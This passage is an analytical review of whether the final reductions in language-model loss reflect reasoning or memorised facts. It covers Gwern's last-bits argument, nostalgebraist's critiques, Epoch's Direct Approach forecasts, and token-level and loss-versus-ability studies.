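Several accounts can be true at once, because they concern different resources. A network could be too narrow, have too little text to detect distant relationships, and still acquire some skills suddenly. None of them ranks improvements by their usefulness to people. The hierarchy comes closest to predicting that harder reasoning is learned late, but easy skills could also be learned late under it if they are rare enough.

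Total loss can't distinguish these possibilities, because they all produce similar curves. The distribution of gains across tokens is more informative. Less interference and more averaging should usually improve predictions slightly on many tokens, while a newly learned skill should improve them a lot on the few tokens that need it. Michaud and colleagues found both patterns in their Pythia measurements, so discrete skills may be only part of the explanation.

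## The argument that the last bits of loss hold the hardest reasoning

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the essayist Gwern argues that the final small reductions in a model's loss take the most intelligence and are worth the most. His argument makes it plausible that a tiny fall in loss can be very valuable. But it doesn't show that the reductions developers can afford are that valuable, and we can't tell from the average loss whether they are.

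### The premises

The argument has four steps:

1. People use logic, cause and effect, and knowledge of other people when they write, so a model that predicted their text as well as possible would have to capture these things too.
2. Training picks up simple, common regularities first, such as letter frequencies, spelling and grammar.
3. The errors that remain are in cases that need consistency, an understanding of causes, or theory of mind, which means working out what other people believe and want.
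4. The final bits therefore require the most intelligence and are the most valuable.

Gwern illustrates the second step with rough numbers from watching small models that predict one character at a time. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning letter frequencies cuts that to about 5 bits, spelling and punctuation to 3 or 4, and associations between words to under 3. At about 2 bits the model's sentences start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 its text sounds human for a few sentences.

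Gwern's example of a later stage is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that chose between "he" and "she" at random would have a loss 1 bit higher on that word than a model that was sure of "she". Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, this is 0.014 bits per character, in line with his figure of under 0.02. Yet any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Some errors are rarer still, such as calling a character dead ten sentences after calling him alive. Gwern estimates that they add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss.

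The third premise is weaker than the second, and Gwern's own account of learning suggests why. He says a model can learn a separate solution for each common problem, and may see too few examples of a very rare one to do more than memorise them. General reasoning is most useful for moderately rare problems. If he is right, a model could gain the very last bits mostly by memorising facts.

He supports the fourth premise with an analogy to people, who handle everyday actions about equally well and differ mainly in rare decisions, one of which can put someone in prison. A small improvement in average decision quality would matter a great deal if it came from those decisions. But training gives no extra weight to the tokens that matter most to people.

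Gwern also put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argued that a model with a lower loss could replace people in any job that consists of writing text. In 2022, Chinchilla had a loss below that on web pages, but it could not replace people in this way. The failed prediction isn't evidence about the order in which models learn, however.

### Reasoning and trivia in the average

Suppose that one token in 10,000 decides whether an argument is valid, and that a model goes from giving the right token a probability of 50 percent to giving it 99 percent. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls by

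(1/10,000) × ln(0.99/0.50) ≈ 0.00007 nats

Nobody would notice this improvement on a loss curve, even though the model would have gone from guessing to being almost always right. The 0.12-nat fall in loss predicted for a hundredfold increase in Chinchilla's compute would leave room for about 1,800 improvements of this size. A small fall in loss therefore does not count against the last-bits claim.

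This calculation doesn't support the claim either. The loss would fall by exactly as much if the token were a minor footballer's birthplace, with the same frequency and the same change in probability. It would also fall by that much if the model learned a fact that came up once in 100,000 tokens and that it had given a probability of one in a thousand. So we can't tell from the loss whether the 1,800 improvements are steps in arguments or facts such as birthplaces.

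In a comment on his post *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist describes how a model could lower its loss by memorising text rather than learning to reason. He points out that compressing a text doesn't require understanding it, since an ordinary file compressor can shrink an advanced mathematics book. A model that knows grammar and common phrases can use them to store many passages in little space. Its predictions on similar passages would then improve, and it might seem to reason in some contexts and fail in others. He takes this kind of unreliability as a sign that the model has memorised examples of reasoning.

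Gwern noticed that the final fractions of loss seemed to make a substantial difference to the text language models wrote. He also cites image classifiers that kept getting better at transferring what they had learned to new tasks after they had almost stopped improving on their original task. The first is one reader's impression, and the second concerns a different kind of model, but both suggest that some late improvements are more than trivia.

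### Whether GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss

Gwern says the argument alone had never convinced him. Some algorithms can solve any problem in theory but would need impossibly large computers, and text prediction might have been another of these. The world might have too little text to teach subtle reasoning amid the noise. The models might have to be far larger than anyone could build, or the standard designs might stop improving too soon. A model might also keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning to reason.

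He concluded from GPT-3 that these obstacles weren't fatal. He wrote that halving GPT-2's loss had given GPT-3 much more knowledge and flexibility, and he asked what a further fall of about 30 percent would bring.

The halving appears to come from a mix-up of units. For GPT-2, Gwern took a perplexity of about 10 and calculated log₂ 10, which gives 3.32 bits per token. For GPT-3, he used a scaling formula with the model's compute of 3,640 petaflop-days:

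2.57 × 3,640^−0.048 = 1.73

This result is almost certainly in nats, because Kaplan's law for compute uses nats and gives 1.76 for the same amount of compute. GPT-2's loss in nats was ln 10, or 2.30, so the loss fell by about a quarter. That fraction is approximate because the two losses were measured on different test texts. Perplexity fell from 10 to about 5.7, or by about 43%.

The correction doesn't undermine Gwern's argument. If GPT-3's new abilities came with half the fall in loss that he thought, each unit of reduction in loss brought more ability. But the correction does change how the next step compares with the last. He projected that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss to 1.24, which looked like a smaller step. In consistent units, that is a fall of 28 percent, slightly larger than the last one.

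However, a loss of 1.24 nats is probably unattainable on such text, because the formula sets no lower limit on loss. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws contradict each other at large scales. Beyond about 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, which is less than three times what GPT-3 used, their compute law predicts a lower loss than their data law allows. The two laws cross at about 1.7 nats per token, which Kaplan's team suggested might be a rough estimate of the entropy of language.

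### The cost of the last sliver

Nostalgebraist agrees that more compute and data will keep lowering the loss, that the loss could fall all the way to the entropy of text, and that a perfect predictor would have a large share of all human abilities. But he objects that we can't infer from this how fast abilities improve. Making a model noticeably smarter might take ten times the compute or 10¹⁰⁰ times.

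He imagines that most of the abilities people want come from removing the very last of the loss above the floor. The last-bits claim would then be an argument for long timelines, because the last bits also take the most compute to remove. Under the two Chinchilla fits, cutting Chinchilla's reducible loss to 0.001 nats would take between 2 trillion and 3 quadrillion times its compute.

Such small differences would also be hard to measure. If two models' losses on the same token typically differ by 0.5 nats in either direction for unrelated reasons, detecting an average difference of 0.00007 nats would take about 200 million tokens of test text.

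Nostalgebraist's unfinished notes describe one way the last bits of loss could hold valuable abilities. In Sharma and Kaplan's geometric theory, loss falls more slowly when the data vary in more dimensions. They suggested that the data might be shaped like a pancake, so thin in some dimensions that only very large models could detect any structure there. If those dimensions held many of the higher abilities, loss would start to fall more slowly just as models began to learn them. This is speculation, and nobody has shown that language data have such a shape.

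He also doubted that GPT-3 was much smarter than GPT-2. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks in OpenAI's tests as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned on each task. A larger model might also score better only because it was better at inferring what the prompt asked for. He thought scaling mainly made existing abilities more reliable, and predicted that larger models wouldn't be "smart" in any way GPT-3 wasn't.

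That prediction now looks wrong, since later models far surpassed GPT-3 in mathematics and programming. He had already withdrawn some of his claims in 2021 and added a note about early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, where scores on some tasks jumped at around 100 billion parameters. But post-training also contributed to the later models' abilities, so their success doesn't show how much the fall in loss helped.

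Another writer, janus, replied that small gains in accuracy can determine whether a model completes a task with many steps. Useful abilities could then appear well before the loss nears its floor. Nostalgebraist answered that writing a long text also takes many steps, yet the quality of generated text improves gradually. Janus's argument therefore applies only where a model's accuracy on each step is in the range where a small gain changes the outcome.

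### Loss as evidence that a text is not human

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to calculate how close a model's loss needs to get to the floor. Working with Epoch AI, which calls their method the Direct Approach, they treated the reducible loss as a measure of how easily a judge could tell the model's text from a person's.

Imagine an ideal judge who knows the true probabilities p and the model's probabilities q. The judge begins with even odds that a person or the model wrote a text, and each token multiplies the odds in favour of a person by p/q. If a person did write it, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token, which is the reducible loss, L − E. The number of tokens the judge needs to reach odds of 100 to 1 is therefore about

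k = ln 100 / (L − E) ≈ 4.6 / (L − E)

With the published Chinchilla constants, this gives the following lengths.

| Reducible loss (nats) | Tokens an ideal judge needs | Compute (Chinchilla = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.247 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.124 | 37 | about 100 |
| 0.01 | 460 | about 1 billion |
| 0.001 | 4,600 | about 3 quadrillion |

Each halving of the reducible loss doubles the length of text that the judge needs to tell the model from a person. The last-bits claim can therefore be stated more exactly as the claim that the final reductions in loss let a model imitate people over longer and longer passages. The judge needs only a sentence or two to identify a model with 0.124 nats of reducible loss left, but could need several pages to identify one with 0.001 nats left.

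People are worse judges than this, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens by a "slowdown" factor. They had no measurements of this factor, but according to Epoch's *Direct Approach interactive model*, an internal poll put its median at 53, with 70 percent of the probability between about 10 and 290.

The next step is to decide how long a text the model must be able to write before an expert can tell it from human writing. Barnett and Besiroglu use scientific papers as their example, because AI that automated science would probably transform the economy. Epoch's default range for this length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The length determines the required loss, and the scaling law then gives the compute needed to reach that loss.

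At the middle of that range, about 21,000 tokens, and with a slowdown of 53, the reducible loss has to fall to about 0.012 nats. This takes roughly 2 × 10³² operations with the published constants and roughly 10³⁰ with the corrected ones. A change of 0.13 nats in the estimated floor therefore changes the required compute by a factor of more than a hundred. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) also gives an earlier forecast with the correction.

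### What the calculation assumes

The central assumption is that indistinguishability implies competence. If a model's papers had flaws that human papers lacked, an expert could use those flaws to tell them apart. A theorem in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) supports part of this. Let D be the divergence per token. Any test that reads the next k tokens can distinguish model text from real text with an advantage of at most

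√(kD/2)

The advantage is the difference between how often the test flags each kind of text. The test could check for anything, including whether a short calculation is correct. At D = 0.001, a test that reads 20 tokens has an advantage of at most 10 percentage points. At D = 0.124, the formula gives more than 100 points, so it sets no limit. Even a 10-point limit would allow a model to fail completely on a tenth of passages, which could be the ones that need the hardest reasoning.

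Another problem is that the loss measures evidence in text that people wrote, but the judge in this method reads text that the model writes. Suppose a model gives 99 percent of its probability to the right distribution and 1 percent to nonsense tokens that no person would write. Its reducible loss is only 0.01 nats, so the formula predicts that an ideal judge needs 460 tokens. But when the model writes, it produces a nonsense token about once every 100 tokens, and the judge can identify the model from the first one. Barnett and Besiroglu's equations separate the two directions of divergence, but a scaling law for loss provides only one of them.

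*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) raises the related objection that the derivation assumes evidence builds up steadily, so that the judge stops just after passing the chosen confidence level. A model might instead write almost perfectly but occasionally make an obvious blunder. Nostalgebraist found that language models of the time did this. In one passage by GPT-3, the wizard Dumbledore dies and then turns up alive in hospital, before the text abruptly becomes a cheerful film review.

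The same review calls the slowdown factor doubtful, because judges who knew they were too cautious could correct for their caution. Real judges probably also misread some evidence and move toward the wrong conclusion. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the factor with an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90 percent sure who wrote it.

The calculation also assumes that the statistics of language stay the same over time and show up fully in a long enough sample. Barnett and Besiroglu admit that this isn't true of real language. They take E to be the true entropy of text, but Barnett agrees in *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a blog post about the method, that a limited context window could keep a model from reaching it.

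### What the method forecast

Barnett wrote that the method would most likely be useless for forecasting, though he hoped it could improve on the alternatives. His central estimate was that transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution, would require 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ operations with 2022 algorithms. He considered 10⁴⁰ a reasonable upper bound.

Epoch combined the compute requirement with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. The first public version, in May 2023, had a median arrival date of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Convergence Analysis quoted a median of 2033 in May 2024. Epoch's page, whose last listed update is from March 2024, gives 2029, with a 57 percent probability by 2030. The dates moved partly because of faster assumed growth in spending and algorithms, so they are weak evidence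 about the link between loss and ability. Epoch also warns that the output isn't its authors' overall view.

Forecasters in the XPT, a tournament on existential risks, thought transformative AI was much less likely than the model did, even when the model used their own estimates for some of its inputs. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters' direct estimate was 3.75 percent. For the experts, the figures were 65 and 16 percent. The gaps could mean that the forecasters were inconsistent, or that they rejected the idea that enough compute would bring transformative AI.

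Readers of Barnett's post objected that an important scientific paper goes beyond earlier papers, so a model could imitate typical papers without discovering anything. They also argued that a short equation can take far more thought than its length suggests, and that science requires experiments, while a model trained only on existing text can't observe the world. Barnett replied that he was trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long sequences, and he agreed that this might not be enough to transform science.

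### Imitation beyond human ability

The Direct Approach gives an upper bound on the compute required, because a model can be very capable without resembling a person. Barnett and Besiroglu's example is Go, where a program can play extremely well in a style easily distinguished from a human's. Developers can also train a model to give correct answers without needing it to write like a person. Epoch allowed for this by shrinking the requirement toward 10²⁵ operations, so that an estimate of 10³² became 10³⁰. Epoch chose the size of the adjustment by judgement, and the true requirement could be much lower.

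Learning to predict human text doesn't limit a model to human ability. A physicist can read a measurement off an instrument, but a model predicting that number in the physicist's paper has to work it out from the rest of the text. Nostalgebraist notes that a perfect predictor would also have to translate between any two languages that any linguist knows and imitate a debate among the world's leading economists, a combination of abilities that no single person has.

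But a model that can predict text this well doesn't necessarily write above human level. When the preceding text suggests a careless author, the best prediction includes that author's mistakes. Nostalgebraist concludes that people can greatly underestimate what a model could do if they judge it by how it continues a text. Removing the last bits of loss may therefore give a base model abilities that appear only after developers train it to use them.

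## Which words a model predicts better as its loss falls

The last-bits claim is about particular words, so researchers can test it by taking the average loss apart. They run two models on the same text and compare the losses token by token. The two can be a small and a large model, or an early and a late checkpoint, which is a copy saved during training. If a group of tokens g makes up a share w_g of the text and has an average loss of ℓ_g, then

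L(before) − L(after) = Σ w_g × [ℓ_g(before) − ℓ_g(after)]

Each term is one group's contribution to the fall. The last-bits claim predicts that tokens that need reasoning contribute most of the late fall.

Comparisons of this kind show that a model's predictions of connecting words and punctuation stop improving early. Related experiments show that extra parameters help a model recall facts more than they help it use its context. None of these studies measures how much of the later fall in loss comes from reasoning.

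Tokens are easy to group by how often they occur, by part of speech or by a fully trained model's loss on them, but much harder to group by whether predicting them needs reasoning. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses the three easy groupings. It labels each word's part of speech with a standard program, then gives each token the label that covers most of its characters.

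### Words that stop improving early

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) followed individual tokens through the training of OPT, a family of open models from Meta. They used six model sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and 102,350 tokens from old books. For each token, they fitted a straight line to its perplexity (one divided by the probability the model gave it) over the remaining checkpoints. If the slope was statistically significant, they classed the token as improving when perplexity fell and worsening when it rose. They classed a token as stagnated if it had no significant slope and its perplexity started and ended within 5 percent of its average. About 60 percent of tokens fit one of these classes, and most of the rest fluctuated too much to classify.

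The share of stagnated tokens grew as training went on. Tokens on which the 1.3-billion-parameter model stagnated after a tenth of its training also stagnated in larger models, but smaller models were still improving on tokens where the largest model had stagnated. Larger models therefore seem to stop improving first on the same tokens as smaller models, and then on others. Most of the stagnated tokens were prepositions, determiners such as "the", punctuation and the later parts of words. This supports the early part of Gwern's account, in which models learn simple, common patterns first.

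The tokens that got worse are harder to interpret. Xia and colleagues checked their parts of speech and their positions in the text and found no obvious pattern. When the 1.3-billion-parameter model got worse on a set of tokens, larger models also got worse on them at first but then improved, so scale clearly helps with these tokens.

When the researchers plotted each class of tokens against average loss instead of compute, the curves for different model sizes nearly coincided. At equal average loss, a small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly had improved on much the same tokens. The main exception was the set of tokens on which the 1.3-billion-parameter model got worse and never recovered. All the OPT models had the same training text and similar training methods, so the order in which models improve on different tokens might change with other text or methods.

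The same team looked for text that small models predict better than large ones. They generated it by subtracting the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from those of the 125-million-parameter model and choosing among the tokens with a positive difference. The results were mostly grammatical but implausible. One continued "Fortunately, the day wasn't all" with "that great". Larger models predicted these texts worse, including GPT-Neo models, which were trained on different data. The 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model got better at predicting them early in training and worse later. Small models had evidently learned grammar well, and larger models were better at predicting which grammatical sentences people would write. That improvement could come from reasoning about meaning, but also from learning which phrases are common.

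### Gains and losses that cancel

When average loss falls slightly, the loss on individual tokens can change much more. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and found that loss falls quickly for about 5,000 steps, then abruptly starts to fall more slowly. They attribute most of the slowdown to what they call zero-sum learning, in which improving the predictions of some tokens worsens the predictions of others.

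Let Δℓᵢ be the change in loss on token i between two checkpoints. Mircea and colleagues measure how far the changes cancel by

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

D is 0 if every token improves and 1 if improvements on some tokens fully cancel the worsening on others. If M is the average absolute change in a token's loss, the change in average loss is M × (1 − D). During the slowdown, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would have slowed progress by a factor of 1.5, and D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would have slowed it by a factor of 10.

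If the loss on each token changes by an average of 0.5 nats in either direction (M) and 95% of that change cancels out (D = 0.95), the average loss falls by only 0.025 nats. Tokens that improve lower the average by about 0.26 nats, and tokens that worsen raise it by about 0.24. The average loss can therefore fall by a few hundredths of a nat while the model gets much better at predicting some tokens and much worse at predicting others. D was lower when the researchers compared checkpoints further apart, so some of these changes are temporary.

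Where text is unpredictable, even a perfect correction raises the loss on some tokens, so cancellation isn't always a sign of inefficient learning. In the earlier example of "cup" and "pot", a model that corrects both probabilities to 0.5 reaches the entropy floor. Its loss falls by 0.69 nats whenever "cup" occurs but rises by 0.41 whenever "pot" does, so D is 0.74. The measurements don't separate this effect from real competition between skills.

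Larger models had less cancellation after the slowdown. At that stage, doubling the number of training steps lowered the loss by about 0.9 percent for the smallest model and 2.4 percent for the 472-million-parameter model. Mircea and colleagues suggest that more parameters give a model more ways to improve on many tokens at once. They didn't report which kinds of token the models predicted better and which they predicted worse, so their results can't show whether the added parameters help with reasoning or with trivia.

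### Common words and rare words

If late gains came from rare knowledge, rare words might account for them. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) splits the loss of three Pythia models by word frequency. The common group is the 2,500 most frequent words in FineWeb-Edu, which make up 74 percent of that text.

| Pythia model | Average loss (nats) | Loss on common words (nats) | Common words' share of total loss |
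|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 4.32 | 4.48 | about 48% |
| 1 billion | 2.51 | 3.76 | almost 70% |
| 6.9 billion | 2.26 | 3.38 | almost 70% |

The loss on common words is higher than the overall average, apparently because each of the 2,500 words counts equally, no matter how often it occurs.

From 160 million to 1 billion parameters, most of the fall in loss seems to come from less common words, although Kim concludes that larger models improve mainly on frequent ones. Multiplying the shares in the last column by the average loss gives common words a contribution of about 2.07 nats in the smallest model and 1.76 in the next. Common words therefore account for only about 0.3 of the 1.81 nats by which the loss fell. The smallest model may be unusual, however, because this drop is much larger than the next one.

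The improvement from the step to 6.9 billion parameters is closer to a late gain. If common words' share of the loss stayed at 70 percent, they contributed about 70 percent of the 0.25-nat fall. An error of one percentage point in the shares before and after the step could put their contribution anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent, so common words probably account for at least half of the improvement.

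This is consistent with the last-bits claim, because predicting a common word can require a rare skill. The word "not" might decide whether a sentence fits the argument before it, and "seven" might be the result of a calculation. A rare word might need no reasoning if it is a name the model can copy from the previous line.

The tokenizer also affects which words a model predicts better. When Kim enlarged the vocabulary of a small model from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens, the average loss fell from 3.18 to 3.14 nats, but the loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.2 to 13.4. Larger vocabularies improved predictions of common words but worsened predictions of rare ones, whereas larger Pythia models did not get worse on rare words.

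*SuperBPE* (2025) compares two models with 8 billion parameters, one of which uses a tokenizer that can join several words into one token. That model had a slightly higher average loss but did better on a wide variety of tests. It had fewer tokens with very high loss, and also fewer very easy ones, because its tokenizer had merged many easy words into longer tokens. Leaving three types of very common token out of the average made its loss 0.02 bits per byte lower than the other model's. So a difference of that size in average loss can depend on how a model handles easy words.

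### What word sequences already explain

An n-gram model uses counts of word sequences to predict each word from the n − 1 words before it, and it can make many of the same predictions as a language model. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) asked how much of language models' behaviour such counts explain. They tested over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on over 110,000 words in sentences that none of the models had seen in training.

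They tried to predict the logarithm of the probability a model gave each word from three quantities: the word's overall frequency, its probability under a 5-gram model, and how similar its meaning was to that of the preceding words. Early in training, these explained between 86 and 98 percent of the variance, depending on the model. That share then fell, most sharply for the largest models, but it never dropped below half after the first few steps of training.

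The largest Pythia models moved away from these simple rules during the phase of training when they began to beat smaller models on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' later predictions reflect more complex cues. That fits the last-bits claim, but the researchers counted sequences of at most five words, so the part of the predictions that the simple rules don't explain could also reflect longer memorised phrases.

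A formula that explains half of the variance does not necessarily account for half of the fall in loss. If a language model's loss were exactly one nat lower than the formula's on every word, the formula would explain all the variance and still predict much worse. The same caution applies to a result by Nguyen, cited by Michaelov and colleagues, in which n-gram rules matched a model's top prediction 68 to 79 percent of the time. Nguyen's procedure chose the best rule separately for each token, which makes a match more likely.

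The blog post *Dmitry's Koan* states, without giving a measurement, that sequences of three or four words explain almost all the difference in loss between an untrained model and a large Llama model. Even if this is true, those sequences may explain little of the later gains. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. If an n-gram model, which predicts each token from the few before it, reached 4 nats and a large language model reached 2, the n-gram model would account for 77 percent of the fall. But its perplexity would be 55, compared with 7 for the large language model. The post also notes that an n-gram model has a worse loss than even GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models.

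In this example, the 0.25 nats between the two larger Pythia models would be only about 3 percent of the total fall in loss. Word sequences could therefore explain most of what a model has learned since training began but none of its most recent improvement.

### Facts, context and code

Shrinking a model is another way to find out what its extra parameters do. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) deleted weights from four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. They measured how many weights they could delete before accuracy fell by 5 percent of its original value, both on questions that required memory and on questions that required the text in the prompt.

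| Task | Where the answer comes from | Weights deleted at a 5 percent drop |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, question only | Memory | 30% |
| WebQuestions, question only | Memory | 40% |
| TriviaQA with a supporting passage | Memory or the passage | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions with a supporting passage | Memory or the passage | 60% |
| DisentQA, with made-up facts in the passage | The passage | 70% |
| Learning a simple rule from examples | The prompt | 60% |

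Models that were smaller from the start showed the same pattern. Parameter count therefore matters more for recalling facts than for finding an answer in the prompt. This suggests that much of the benefit of adding only parameters is better recall. But Jin and colleagues measured accuracy on whole answers, so we can't tell from their results what share of a fall in loss comes from better recall. Their tasks for testing use of the prompt were also fairly simple, and following a long argument might depend much more on model size.

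Adding training text has a different effect from adding parameters. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) measured models' loss on the correct answers in 19 sets of tests, some on factual knowledge and some on code. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of compute, and at each level looked for the model size with the lowest loss on each kind of test. At a fixed level of compute, a larger model trains on less text, so the best size shows whether a skill depends more on parameters or on text.

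Knowledge tasks benefited more from larger models, and code tasks from more training text. Part of the difference came from the mixture of training text, because the best model size for a skill rose with that skill's share of the text. At the lowest level of compute, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of knowledge-rich text from 22 to 85 percent and the share of code from 11 to over 80 percent. Knowledge still needed more parameters than code when each had the same share. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, since a general rule can't replace a list of unrelated facts.

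The same experiments show that loss on web pages can be a poor measure of a particular skill. As the researchers raised the ratio of code to knowledge in the training text, the loss on two collections of web text rose steadily while the loss on code fell. Adding code lowered the loss on code tests by more than moving up to the next level of compute did.

If code is a reasonable proxy for reasoning, a late fall in loss on web text may reflect gains in knowledge more than gains in reasoning, especially when the fall comes from adding parameters. This is an inference from how the losses responded to different training mixtures. The researchers did not break down the gains on ordinary web pages by skill.

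### Whether the late gains are reasoning

The tests of recall give the best evidence about facts. None of these studies isolates the gain in predicting style, but one result from Xia and colleagues shows that larger models improve in ways that need no understanding of the content. They replaced between 20 and 100 percent of the tokens in film subtitles with random ones, and larger models still had lower loss, even when every token was random. Larger models were evidently better at adapting to the kind of text they were given, but the experiment doesn't show how much this helps on ordinary prose.

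Copying and inference are hard to separate because both use earlier text. Scheibner and colleagues found that loss at long contexts keeps falling late in training. The model might be getting better at repeating a character's name from an earlier chapter, or at working out what that character would do. Their measurement shows how much a longer context helps, but not which earlier passage mattered or how the model used it. Inference could therefore account for most of the late improvement or a small part of it, and these studies don't show which.

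Even if researchers had the loss on every token, they would have to agree on which tokens need reasoning. Gwern treated choosing "she" after "Janelle" as a sign of a fairly advanced model, but a model may only need to have learned that Janelle is usually a woman's name. Similarly, a model could predict the arrival time in "The train left at 14:10 and took 35 minutes, so it arrived at 14:45" by adding the numbers, using a timetable learned in training, or copying the time from an earlier paragraph. A small and a large model might use different methods. Whether a token needs reasoning therefore depends partly on what else the model has learned and what else the text contains.

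Roberts and colleagues found reasoning hard to define, so they used code as a proxy for it. They acknowledge that other kinds of reasoning may scale differently and that people can dispute which skill a test measures. Code is also an imperfect proxy at the token level, since much of a program consists of brackets, indentation and names that appeared a few lines earlier.

Made-up facts like those Jin and colleagues used could reduce the dependence on labels. If the journey in the example took 40 minutes instead of 35, a model that calculates the arrival time should favour 14:50, while one that has memorised the timetable should still favour 14:45. Researchers could make such changes throughout a sample of ordinary text, leaving out cases where the new answer already appears, and compare two models whose average losses are close. The tokens where only the better model's prediction changes to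 match would give a first estimate of how much of the gain came from inference.

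## Whether equal loss means equal ability in training experiments

Researchers can test the link between loss and ability without deciding which words need reasoning. They train models that differ in size, training text or method, pick out those that reached the same loss, and compare their scores on downstream tasks. If the scores match, a forecaster who can predict loss needs only one curve per task, relating loss to score. If they don't, scores also depend on how a model reached its loss.

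Models with equal pretraining loss get closely matching test scores when they share their training text and design and researchers test them without further training. The scores match less well when the text or design differs. The clearest exceptions appear after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task.

Mathematically, two models with the same pretraining loss need not have the same scores. A model's probability of giving a particular answer depends on its loss on the tokens of that answer, while the pretraining loss averages over all kinds of text. If a tenth of the text is code, a model whose loss is 0.18 nats lower than another's on code and 0.02 nats higher on everything else has the same average loss but is better at programming. Equal loss means equal ability only if training always spreads the loss over different kinds of text in the same way.

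### One curve for models of different sizes

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on six English and six Chinese tasks, including factual recall, reading comprehension, school mathematics and exams.

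On each test, the scores of all three models fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. For example, two of the models had indistinguishable scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, at a loss of about 2.0. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on TriviaQA and −0.80 on MMLU. The overlap between models of different sizes is much better evidence that loss is what matters than these correlations, which would be weak evidence alone because loss and scores both improve during training.

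Checkpoints from the middle of a run can be misleading, because developers usually shrink the training steps toward the end, which improves the model. Du and colleagues therefore also trained 28 smaller models to completion, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. These models also fell largely on common curves, as did most of the points that the researchers read off published charts for Meta's LLaMA models. But the largest LLaMA model did worse than smaller ones at equal loss during the first tenth of its training, possibly because of smoothing in the published charts.

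The single curve fits Xia and colleagues' finding that small and large OPT models with equal average loss had improved on much the same tokens. It fits less well with Roberts and colleagues' finding that knowledge benefits more from parameters and code more from training text. If they are right, a large model trained briefly should answer slightly more factual questions correctly than a small model with the same loss. The difference may be too small to see on Du's charts.

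Presumably only the 32-billion-parameter model reached the lowest losses, so Du and colleagues had no second model to compare with it there. The last-bits claim concerns these losses, where it is hardest to check whether equal loss means equal ability.

### A threshold in the loss

On eight of the twelve tasks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they were no better than random guessing until the loss reached about 2.2 nats, then climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start, so the format doesn't explain the delay on the exams. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tasks are harder. They found the same threshold with scores that give partial credit, though other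 researchers argue that such thresholds are artefacts of scoring.

The effect of a small reduction in loss therefore depends on the starting loss. On MMLU, reducing loss from 2.30 to 2.25 nats did not improve performance, but an equal reduction below 2.2 did.

Du and colleagues define an ability as emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. They then show why such an ability seems to appear at a particular model size. With the amount of training text fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters N as E + (N₀/N)^α, where E is the loss of an unlimited model trained on that text. A model passes a threshold η when

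N ≥ N₀ × (η − E)^(−1/α)

With an exponent of 0.34, reaching a threshold half as far above E takes about eight times as many parameters. So even if new abilities appeared at evenly spaced losses, each would take a larger increase in model size than the one before. Du and colleagues also warn that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

The evidence for a single curve is weaker on the four harder tasks. All 28 smaller models scored close to chance on them, so their agreement means little. Only the three long training runs show what happens below the threshold.

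### Repeated and paraphrased text

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) tested models that had reached their loss in different ways. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on text from one corpus, Dolma-3. They trained some on a single pass through the text, and others on up to 64 passes or on the text together with paraphrases, such as lists of questions and answers, that a small language model had written.

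The researchers extended the Chinchilla formula to count each extra token as a fraction of a fresh one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

Here D is the number of fresh tokens, D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased ones, and η (a different quantity from Du's threshold) is the value of an extra token, between 0 and 1. Because η shrinks as D′ grows, extra tokens help only up to a limit. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the fitted constants imply that endless repetition helps as much as adding fresh text about four times as long as the original, while endless paraphrasing helps only as much as adding about 0.7 times the original length.

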